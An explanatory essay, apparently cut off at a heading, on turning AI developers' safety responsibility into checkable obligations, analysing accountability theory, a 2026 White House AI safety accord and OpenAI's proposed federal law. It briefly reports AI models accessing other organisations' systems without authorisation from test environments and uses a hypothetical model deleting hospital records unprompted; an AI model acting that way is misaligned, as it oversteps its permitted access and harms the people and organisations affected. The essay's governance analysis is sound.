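# From responsibility to concrete measures: how accountability for AI safety becomes specific obligations

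## What it means to be accountable for AI safety

Accountability for AI safety means that the organisations that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems must explain what they did to prevent harm, answer questions about it, and face consequences if they did too little. The harms range from a wrong medical diagnosis to a break-in to a computer network carried out with a model's help. Most of the recent rules concern frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) and the few companies that develop them.

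AI companies and the governments that deal with them readily say that developers are responsible for safety. An engineer cannot tell from that statement which tests to run, and an outsider cannot check it. Making it more concrete requires separating four ideas that people often confuse: responsibility, obligation, accountability and legal liability.

### One harm, four ideas

Suppose a company releases a model that can operate a computer on a customer's behalf, and says on its website that it is responsible for its models' safety. Five months later, the model deletes a batch of patient records while running in a hospital's back office, and a patient receives the wrong drug.

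The website states a responsibility, a general claim that the company ought to see to the model's safety, without specifying any action. An obligation is a duty specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the company performed it. For example, before releasing the model, the company might have to test it on 500 tasks in which a careless step would destroy data, and publish how often it takes that step. A law might impose this duty, or the company might take it on voluntarily. Either way, an investigator could check after the accident whether the company had performed the duty by asking for the test results.

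A company is accountable to another body if that body can require it to explain why it released a model that deletes records unprompted, judge the explanation and act on that judgement. Legal liability concerns the compensation or penalties the law imposes on the company if the deletion injures a patient.

Any of these can exist without the others. A company that skipped its tests has broken an obligation even if no patient is harmed. One that ran every test may still owe compensation if the law does not require fault. A company that settles a patient's claim privately has dealt with its liability without explaining anything to anyone. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on applications of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), calls liability without accountability "punishment without proof". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's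 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also warns against looking only at who must compensate whom. This warning matters for safety because compensation comes after an injury, whereas a regulator can check before anyone is hurt whether a company ran its tests.

### An actor and a forum

Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on the institutions of the European Union. Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

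In the hospital case, the forum might be a safety regulator. The company has to hand over its test records and explain why it thought the model was ready. The regulator can ask further questions, such as why the tests never covered medical records. It then decides whether the company's conduct was good enough and can fine the company or order changes.

Scholars have disputed whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition, since some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from giving out information without commitment. The consequences don't have to occur, so a forum that approves of what it hears is still a forum. They can be informal, as when a scandal ends a career, and a different body may impose them. Audit offices, for instance, usually expose waste and leave parliament to act. Kun (2025),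 in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same elements in the Magna Carta of 1215. Twenty-five barons formed the forum, any four of them could take a complaint to the king and demand redress, and the threat of force backed their demand.

A company that only publishes principles meets few of these conditions. It addresses the general public, but Bovens requires a specific forum. It publishes voluntarily and can take the page down. The page describes the company's values, while an account would describe its actions. Nobody can require the company to answer questions. Critics can judge it, but against words such as "safe" and "beneficial", which the company is free to interpret. Bad publicity is a possible but unreliable consequence.

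Accountability requires more than publication. Bovens treats openness as an important precondition, and test results on a website give a forum material to examine, but someone still has to scrutinise the results and be able to demand more. Consulting the public before a decision is not enough either, because it lets people contribute views without making anyone justify the decision afterwards.

Some of the confusion arises because "accountability" has two meanings. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a good quality that people credit to an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. A company that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue, so public language is a poor guide to the mechanism. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of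 Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the website of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and found that uses of "safe" and its variants rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. These are yearly totals, so publishing more text would be enough to raise them, and word counts cannot show whether anyone was in a position to question the company about its tests.

A developer may also face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Courts, inspectors, professional bodies, elected politicians and interest groups want different information and judge by different standards. Courts give the clearest verdicts because they work from detailed legal standards, which is one reason to write safety duties in detail.

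### Too many hands

A forum also needs someone to question, and in a large organisation the right person may be hard to find. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extends it to systems that learn from data.

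Many people contributed to the system in the hospital case. One team chose the training data, another designed the tests, and a manager set the release date. A second company wrote the software that connected the model to the records system. The hospital's own staff gave the model permission to delete files. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning often involves even more people, because developers often build on models that other companies have trained, and each of those models is also the work of many people.

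Thompson (2017) explains in *Designing Responsibility* why it is a mistake to blame only individuals or only the organisation. Punishing only individuals means punishing some people who could not have prevented the outcome. Punishing only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did. Thompson also rejects the common excuse that "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuse cleared one person, it would also clear every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. The same reasoning applies to a developer who says that a rival would have released the model anyway.

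One reply is to treat the company as the actor. Bovens notes that courts and administrative bodies often do this, which spares them from working out which official did what. Thompson accepts that organisations should face penalties but wants individuals to be held responsible too, and suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Someone may well have caused "the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well", even though no one person caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill".

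Thompson's larger proposal concerns future failures. After a failure, investigators separate structural faults from personal errors. The organisation then appoints named overseers to monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many people contributed to it. The overseers need both independence and knowledge, which Thompson admits are hard to combine, since the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it. The scheme also adds to the number of people involved, though the overseers have defined duties.

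Oversight works best inside one organisation. An overseer at the developer cannot control the permissions that a hospital grants. When a system passes between organisations, a law or a contract therefore has to divide the duties. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through this chain of organisations as a technical problem that people can solve.

### Nobody in control

A forum may know everyone involved in a failure and still have no one to blame, if each of them can say that the failure was unforeseeable. Software companies have long treated bugs as inevitable. Learning systems make this excuse more plausible because some error is inherent in the method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a predicted accuracy of 94%, based on tests. If it achieves that accuracy in use, its developers can call every missed cancer an expected error.

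In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the premise that a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. For ordinary machines, this condition divides responsibility clearly. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves. An operator who uses it as specified is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification.

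A machine that keeps learning while in use makes it hard to divide responsibility between its operator and its manufacturer. Matthias gives the example of an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove all the errors without stopping it from learning. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

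Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that some harms are blameless. For the rest, blame is indirect and falls on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine to carry more risk than was morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, locate the problem instead in "control gaps", where an agent exercises less control than it morally ought to have.

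Matthias partly anticipates the first reply in a footnote, which concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. This concession matters for AI developers, who may be unable to predict what a model will do in a particular hospital but still decide what to test, whether to release the model and what limits to place on it. People also make many of the later changes. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that providers update language models after release, and that the organisations using them alter the instructions and the documents that the models draw on.

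*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* treats the responsibility gap as several problems with different sources, and criticises both writers who call it insoluble and writers who dismiss it. The reply to Matthias doesn't fully answer his worry. If no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, no one is to blame for the harm, and the patient may bear the loss. How often that happens depends on which tests count as reasonable, and someone has to decide that before the accident.

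### Can principles do the job?

By 2019, organisations had published many guidelines on what AI developers ought to do. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared them and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. They also found that the guidelines differed substantially on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

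Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 AI ethics initiatives and asked how much their agreement on principles mattered. Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where a similar short list of principles has shaped conduct, and argued that AI development lacks four things that make this possible.

1. Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Fear for their reputation may restrain them, but only while the public is paying attention.
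2. Medicine has a professional history, and much of it records failure. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners; the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many fields and share no such account of good practice. Their principles therefore rest on words such as "fairness", which reasonable people understand in conflicting ways.
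3. Medicine has tried methods for turning principles into practice, including ethics committees and the study of past cases. Going from a principle to a norm, and from the norm to a requirement for one system, takes a fresh choice at each step. Agreement on the principle does not justify those choices.
4. Medicine has legal and professional sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and patients can sue. Most software engineers need no licence, so expulsion from a professional body does not stop them working.

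Mittelstadt also cites evidence on codes of conduct. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. None of this research tested AI safety policies, but it gives little reason to expect an unenforced one to have much effect.

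Mittelstadt concludes only that principles are not enough on their own. He grants that they focus public debate, and he proposes additions such as independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk AI. His fourth premise, that AI development lacks legal and professional accountability, has weakened since 2019 because legislatures have begun to pass AI laws. His third, that it lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice, still holds. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help to build a weapon, yet two companies that agree on this can set very different limits on what their models may explain about chemistry. A law that requires "reasonable" safety still leaves the companies to choose those limits.

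Defenders of principles reply that the later work needs a starting point. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, holds that designing systems together would be harder without a common framework, though it says the gap between principles and practice is large. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) gives principles a more specific use. Until formal standards exist, a company's internal auditors can check before release where a system might fail to meet the company's declared principles.

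That is a fair defence of principles as a first step, and it is compatible with Mittelstadt's argument. But the auditors must first decide what would count as failing a principle, so they have to make the hard choice. They also work for the company, so no external forum learns what they found unless they report to someone outside it.

### Four kinds of document

Duties for AI developers appear in four kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and who can enforce them. The kind of document does not determine how precise a duty is. For example, a company can bind itself to running a particular test by a particular date, while a legislature can require only "appropriate" care.

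Principles state values without specifying what to do. One example is the recommendation on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, published in May 2019. *From What to How* compares it with other sets of principles. Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies, sometimes made to a government. For example, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026.

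A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and Wilfley and colleagues cite it as a sign of the company's emphasis on catastrophic risk. A developer can rewrite its own framework, but laws bind developers whether or not they agree. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also let public authorities or courts impose penalties.

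## Writing an obligation that can be checked

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). To turn that statement into an obligation that can be checked, a drafter has to specify who must act, what they must do or achieve, what triggers the duty, how much is enough, when it is due, what proof goes to whom, and what happens if they fail. A gap in any one of these limits how well the obligation can be checked.

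### Seven fields

Take the developer in the hospital case, whose model deleted patient records. A checkable version of its duty, with invented numbers, might read:

> Before each release of a model that can operate a computer, the developer runs the model on 500 tasks in which a careless step would destroy data. The model may take such a step in at most five tasks. The developer sends the full results to the health regulator at least 14 days before release. If the results do not arrive, or the model takes such a step in more than five tasks, the developer may not offer the model to hospitals.

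Each field deals with a different way of escaping the duty.

1. The duty-holder is the organisation or person who must act, here the developer. "Testing will be carried out" has no duty-holder, so the developer, the hospital and the firm that connected their systems can each assume that another of them did it.
2. The required act or result is what the duty-holder must do (run the tasks) or bring about (no more than five failures). If the text asks only for "a serious approach to safety", almost any activity qualifies.
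3. The trigger is the event or measurement that brings the duty into play, here a coming release. Without one, a company can always reply that the moment has not arrived. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points to a US law of 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.
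4. The standard of sufficiency separates enough from too little. If the draft omitted the 500 tasks and the limit of five, a company could run ten easy tasks, fail half of them and still have "tested the model".
5. The deadline fixes when the duty-holder must have finished. A company without a deadline is never late, only still working on it.
6. The evidence is what the duty-holder hands over, and the recipient is whoever gets it. If this field is blank, a company may do everything it promised and have no way of proving it, or do nothing without anyone noticing. The recipient is often the forum in Bovens's sense.
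7. The consequence is what happens after a failure. A regulator that finds a breach and can do nothing about it has learned something, but the company has little reason to behave differently next time.

Filling in the fields gives a first draft, and awkward cases then reveal its gaps. Suppose the developer ran the 500 tasks, trained the model for another week and released the new version. It is unclear whether the developer met its obligation, because "the model" in the draft could mean either version. The drafter has to add that any further training requires a new test. A good way to find such cases is to give the text to two people outside the company and see where their verdicts differ.

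### The Accord, field by field

President Donald Trump signed the Accord alongside the heads of the six companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for the sixth, which most reports in September called xAI and those in December called SpaceX. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) already used SpaceX in September.

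The text takes up a single page, with a second for the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers of controls and audits, which companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
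- an internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The duty-holder field is the most complete, since each signatory is responsible for every layer. But the fourth layer concerns a company's board, so someone checking Musk's company would still need to know whether that means the board of xAI or of SpaceX.

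Most of the required acts consist of setting up a team, an auditor or a committee, and an outsider can check whether one exists. One clause goes further and requires a result, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. A company could break this clause more plainly than any other because an intrusion is a definite event, but the meaning of "unintended" is still open to argument. If a tester tells a model to attack a practice target and it breaks into a real company instead, the tester intended an attack, but not on that company.

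The trigger is only partly specified. Monitoring runs throughout training and deployment, but the published accounts of the Accord mention no event that starts an audit, so audits could take place before every release, once a year or only once.

The standard of sufficiency rests on two phrases, "robust" and "operating as intended". The second depends on what the company itself intended, so it is less exact than it sounds. Suppose a company builds a monitor to check one in every hundred actions its model takes. An auditor can confirm that the monitor does this, and so is operating as intended, without considering whether one in a hundred is enough. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) makes the broader complaint that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards against which others measure the providers' systems.

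In September the Accord had no deadlines. Its evidence goes to the board committee, and the published accounts don't mention anyone outside the company receiving the auditors' findings. As for consequences, Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. In October the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents. Its warning was harsher but named no penalty: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

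### What the December dates filled

On 3 December 2026 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

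| Field | Accord, 29 September | Added on 3 December | Still empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Each signatory company | Nothing | A named person inside each company |
| Required act or result | Controls, team, auditor, board committee; no unintended hacking | A roadmap, minimum internal standards, a committee meeting | What the controls must consist of |
| Trigger | Training and deployment, for monitoring | Nothing | The event that starts an audit |
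| Standard of sufficiency | "Robust"; "operating as intended" | Minimum standards internal to each company | What counts as sufficient, and who outside the company decides |
| Deadline | None | 31 December and 31 January | When auditors must finish |
| Evidence and recipient | Reports to the board committee | An announcement of the roadmap | Anyone outside the company to receive audit findings |
| Consequence of failure | None beyond a moral one | Nothing | Any penalty or remedy |

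The dates let journalists question companies more pointedly than they could in October. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one has missed a date it agreed to.

But the deadlines cover only the easiest part of each task. The Accord calls for an auditor to assess whether the controls work, while the December deadline applies only to hiring the auditor. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and wait two years for the findings because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The roadmap has a similar weakness, since a company meets the deadline by announcing a timeline whose dates it chooses itself.

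A hiring date doesn't establish what kind of audit the company has bought. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for the Accord to include rules for auditors, partly so that firms that do the work properly don't lose business to those that don't. Without such rules, a two-day review of documents and a three-month examination with access to the models would both meet a requirement to hire an auditor. It is also unclear whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it.

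### Must, will, should, aim to, may consider

The last item on the December list is the only one that includes the words "aim to". A company will hire an auditor, for example, but it will only "aim to" hold a committee meeting. If the committee has not met by 1 February, the company could still say it kept its commitment, because it only committed to trying.

If the text read "must hold a meeting", the company would be in breach if it held no meeting, and the word "must" would imply that somebody has the power to act on the breach. "Will hold" can be checked in the same way, by finding out whether the meeting took place, but it expresses a promise rather than a command. In a voluntary document the difference is mostly one of tone, because writing "must" does not give anyone the power to enforce it.

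"Should hold" is weaker because it describes what a good company would do, and a company can depart from it by giving a reason. The Accord uses "should" for its four layers, though Mascellino adds that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not a law follows. News coverage can make the duties sound firmer than they are in the signed text. The Free Press Journal, for example, wrote that companies "must" implement processes and that the document "mandates" controls.

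The wording "aim to hold" means the checker must find out whether the company tried to hold a meeting, rather than whether the committee met, and the evidence for that is in internal emails and calendars. A company that sent invitations in mid-January and found two directors on holiday has kept its word, and arguably so has one that only intended to send them. The checker could fix much of this problem by asking the company to explain publicly why no meeting took place, but the December list doesn't require the company to do so.

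A company cannot violate a provision that it "may consider holding a meeting." Because "may" only grants permission, the company complies whether it decides against a meeting or never considers one. The Accord's line about future regulation is similar. In Mascellino's paraphrase, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws.

Even with a strong verb, a commitment is hard to check if its object is vague. "The company must maintain robust controls" uses the firmest verb but gives a checker almost nothing to look for. If a company "aims to publish its test results by 31 January", anyone can see on 1 February whether the results are there, even though "aims" is one of the weakest verbs. Someone reading a commitment for the first time does well to look at the verb and then at its object.

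### OpenAI's proposal for a federal law

The same unevenness appears in a much longer document, OpenAI's proposal for a US federal law on frontier AI, published on 2 June 2026. Under the proposal, Congress would adopt the common core of three state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, and then stop states from regulating the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, would have a larger role. In a markup published sixteen days later, Khan examines what each provision would need in order to work.

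Some provisions are close to ready. Khan thinks legislators could write the whistleblower protection quickly because earlier statutes offer templates. The duty to publish safety frameworks can borrow from reports that developers already produce. Even these provisions have gaps. The whistleblower provision protects employees who report "severe risks", but the proposal never defines the term. This also weakens the evaluation and liability provisions, which use the same phrase.

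The duty to report critical safety incidents has a duty-holder and a required action, but Khan notes that it lacks a threshold for what counts as an incident, a reporting deadline, a named recipient and confidentiality rules. Khan considers the definition of an incident more important than the duty itself, because it determines whether reports capture real events or "noise or nothing".

The evidence field is the problem for transparency reports, because the developer would write its own safety framework, write the report on it, and decide what to remove for security or trade secrecy. An annual audit would not catch a developer that removed too much, since the auditor tests whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the report is complete. Khan proposes specifying the report's contents and frequency, naming the office that receives it, appointing someone to settle disputes over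 removed passages, and filing a full copy confidentially with a regulator.

Khan's sharpest criticism is of OpenAI's proposal for a mandatory CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. CAISI would also have a deadline, and if it missed that deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal therefore requires developers only to submit to an evaluation, and even that requirement lapses when CAISI is overloaded. Khan would replace the automatic permission with something like a time-limited extension.

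The provision can be defended, partly with arguments from Khan. It keeps a single government office from deciding which models the public may use. A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would also have to publish the findings and its response to them, and it could still face liability for severe harm. Khan finds this workable for most risks, but it isn't workable for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit afterwards does not undo the event.

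Liability is the least developed part. OpenAI's text rules out "blanket safe harbors", meaning general exemptions from responsibility, but it doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who may sue, or whether following the rules counts as a defence. Khan concludes that detecting a breach doesn't make an obligation binding unless the consequence is defined.

By contrast, Khan finds the proposal far more definite about displacing state laws than about how to measure the risks. If Congress enacted the definite parts first, it could displace California's law, which is already in force, years before the federal replacement worked. OpenAI can fairly answer that it offered guiding principles for CAISI and expected others to refine the details. A proposal to Congress binds nobody, so OpenAI broke no promise by leaving gaps for legislators to fill. Legislators can still use those gaps to see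 which parts they would be enacting on trust.

### The case for starting vague

A drafter may leave a field empty on purpose, because general terms are quicker to agree on. The six rivals who met over lunch at the White House would have needed far longer to settle how many failures a test may tolerate. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) says that soft law, meaning rules without legal force, offers this speed and flexibility. It adds that companies are less inclined to fight rules they helped write. Its main example is an executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to submit unreleased models for federal review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access.

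Immature safety practice is a better reason than speed for leaving an obligation imprecise. Khan notes that no accepted method exists for measuring loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A precise limit written today might be based on the wrong measure, and companies would then work to meet it. Detail can also be added later, as it was with the Accord, which got its first dates just over nine weeks after the signing. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the pact only "a start".

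The same article also begins the opposing case. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu read this as a claim that the job was done. A vague text supports both readings, but treating the job as done removes the pressure to write the missing parts. The Federation of American Scientists' article warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise says that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

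A vague obligation also leaves the hard decisions to whoever interprets it later. Under the December dates, each company makes those decisions when it writes its own internal standards. Outsiders who want to judge the result must invent their own criteria, as researchers had to when they scored companies' 2023 commitments to the White House. A company can then reject a poor score by saying it never agreed to the criteria.

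The argument from immature practice is sound, but it justifies less than its proponents tend to claim. It justifies leaving open the standard of sufficiency, and perhaps the trigger, if the trigger depends on a measurement nobody can yet make. But an obligation can still specify who receives an audit report and when the auditor must finish, since neither depends on unsettled science. A drafter who cannot yet write the standard can also specify who will set it, by what date, and what rule applies until then. The Accord's signatories set a date of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards that each company keeps internally. They did not need to know more about how to test a model to name an outside body that would approve those standards.

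## Choosing the kind of duty and who owes it

Suppose a legislature wants to stop thieves from copying a company's AI model. It can order the company to install specific security measures, penalise the company if a theft occurs, or order it to write a security plan and follow it. It can also require "reasonable care" and leave a court to decide, after a theft, whether the company took enough care. The choice determines what a checker looks for and who decides how much protection is enough. The legislature must also choose who owes the duty, because the companies that build, modify and use a model can each prevent different harms.

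### Acts, results and plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in. A rule can require a specific act, such as fitting a filter to a factory chimney. It can instead require a result, such as a limit on the soot that leaves the chimney, and let the factory decide how to meet it. The third kind, which they call management-based regulation, requires the factory to study its own pollution, write a plan to reduce it and, usually, carry out the plan.

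One of their examples is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at each stage of production. It picks the points at which it can control each hazard, sets its own limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how often to check. If a reading falls outside the limit, the plant has to find the cause, fix it and keep the affected food off the market. Inspectors can see the plant's records.

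### When each kind works

Requiring a specific action works best when companies are similar and their technology changes slowly. The regulator then has to find only one good method, and inspectors only have to check that companies use it. When companies differ, the same method costs too much at some and achieves too little at others. Requiring one method also gives companies no reason to look for a better one.

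A rule that requires a result lets companies choose the cheapest method, but the regulator must be able to measure that result, or something closely tied to it, at a tolerable cost. This is difficult in food plants because some meat has to leave before the laboratory results come back, and a few samples can miss contamination. Serious accidents at chemical plants are rare, so a year without one is little evidence that a plant is safe.

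Requiring companies to write their own plans suits industries where the regulator can neither measure the result well nor find one method that fits every company. Companies know their own processes and can spot risks that an inspector would miss. Coglianese and Lazer call this only a potential advantage, because a company can also use its knowledge to write a plan that costs it little and protects nobody. The regulator has to know enough to judge a plan, even if it couldn't write one.

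Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well. Regulators can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging whether a company is safe. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, but their methods change quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer treat change over time, like differences between companies, as a reason against requiring fixed methods. The companies also know far more than any government about their unreleased models.

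### Writing the plan and carrying it out

A legislature that chooses plans must decide whether companies only have to write them or also have to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer approach this with a small model of a company's incentives. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only once it has planned. Beforehand it can only estimate the average gain, E(M). With no rule in place, the company plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. That gives four cases:

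- E(M) is greater than C and M is positive. The company plans and acts unprompted, so a voluntary scheme may be enough.
- E(M) is less than C but M is positive. The company would never have looked, but it acts once it has, so the law needs to require only planning.
- E(M) is greater than C but M is negative. The company studies the problem and then shelves the plan, so the law has to require action.
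- E(M) is less than C and M is negative. The law has to require both, and Coglianese and Lazer think this case is probably the most common.

A Massachusetts law requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one study, about 80% of the surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The facilities were reporting on themselves, and some may have carried out few of their projects, but planning does seem to have changed what many of them did.

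Requiring companies to act on what their planning reveals can discourage them from planning. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a company that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, so the company plans if doing so costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, even before the cost of planning, so the company does better by not looking. An AI developer is in a similar position if a thorough test might oblige it to delay a release. A law that enforces plans therefore also has to make sure that companies look hard for risks.

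### Reasonable care

A duty of reasonable care requires a company to take the precautions that a sensible developer would take in its position, without specifying an act, result or plan. A court decides what those precautions were. This is the ordinary standard in American negligence lawsuits.

In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor, expressed the standard as a formula. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that better security for a model costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 3% to 1%, and that a theft would do $2 billion of damage. The security prevents an average loss of $40 million a year (0.02 × $2 billion), which is more than it costs, so a developer that omits it is careless under Hand's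 formula. A court would struggle to find these figures in practice, because there is little history of such thefts from which to estimate a 3% chance.

The standard can adapt to new technology without a new law, and a company cannot meet it by completing a checklist while ignoring an obvious danger. But a developer learns exactly what the court expected only after the harm has occurred, and another court may expect something else. Someone also has to bring the case and show that carelessness caused the injury. If a thief copies a model and someone uses the copy in an attack three years later, the victims may never learn where the copy came from.

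### One duty in four forms

Each form of duty would be worded differently when applied to the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them and has the necessary hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The example wording below is invented.

| Form | The duty | What a checker examines | How a company can comply and still fail to protect the weights |
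|---|---|---|---|
| Named act | The developer encrypts every stored copy of the weights and exports none without the approval of two named employees. | Settings and access logs | A thief takes a route that the rule does not mention. |
| Named result | No unauthorised person obtains the weights. | Evidence of a theft | It cannot, but a theft may go unnoticed. |
| Plan | The developer writes down who might steal the weights and how it will stop them, publishes the plan and follows it. | The plan, then the company's practice | It follows a weak plan faithfully. |
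| Reasonable care | The developer takes reasonable care to prevent theft of the weights. | Everything the company did, usually after a theft | It takes sensible precautions and a better thief defeats them. |

A duty to achieve a named result is the strictest of the four on paper and the hardest to check. A year with no detected theft might mean that the security was good, that nobody tried, or that somebody stole the weights without leaving a trace. A drafter could instead require a result that is easier to observe, such as that a hired team of attackers, given one employee's laptop and 60 days, fails to copy the weights. A developer can then fail the test before a real theft happens, though the result depends on the attackers' skill.

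A duty to perform a specific act is easy to check but covers little. A legislature risks little by requiring encryption and two-person approval, since they make sense for almost any developer. But a list of required acts meant to cover every possible attack would soon be out of date.

Legislatures can also combine the forms. The Department of Agriculture added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rule for meat plants. A rule can also specify what a plan must contain. Coglianese and Lazer contrast the Massachusetts law, which requires an evaluation of "appropriate" technologies, with a federal rule on chemical accidents, which requires written steps for emergency shutdown, restarting and other specific situations. The federal requirement is easier to check, because an inspector can see at once whether a plan leaves out emergency shutdown, while what counts as "appropriate"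 is open to long dispute. For model weights, a sensible rule would name the few precautions that every developer needs and leave the rest to a plan.

### The plans that frontier AI laws require

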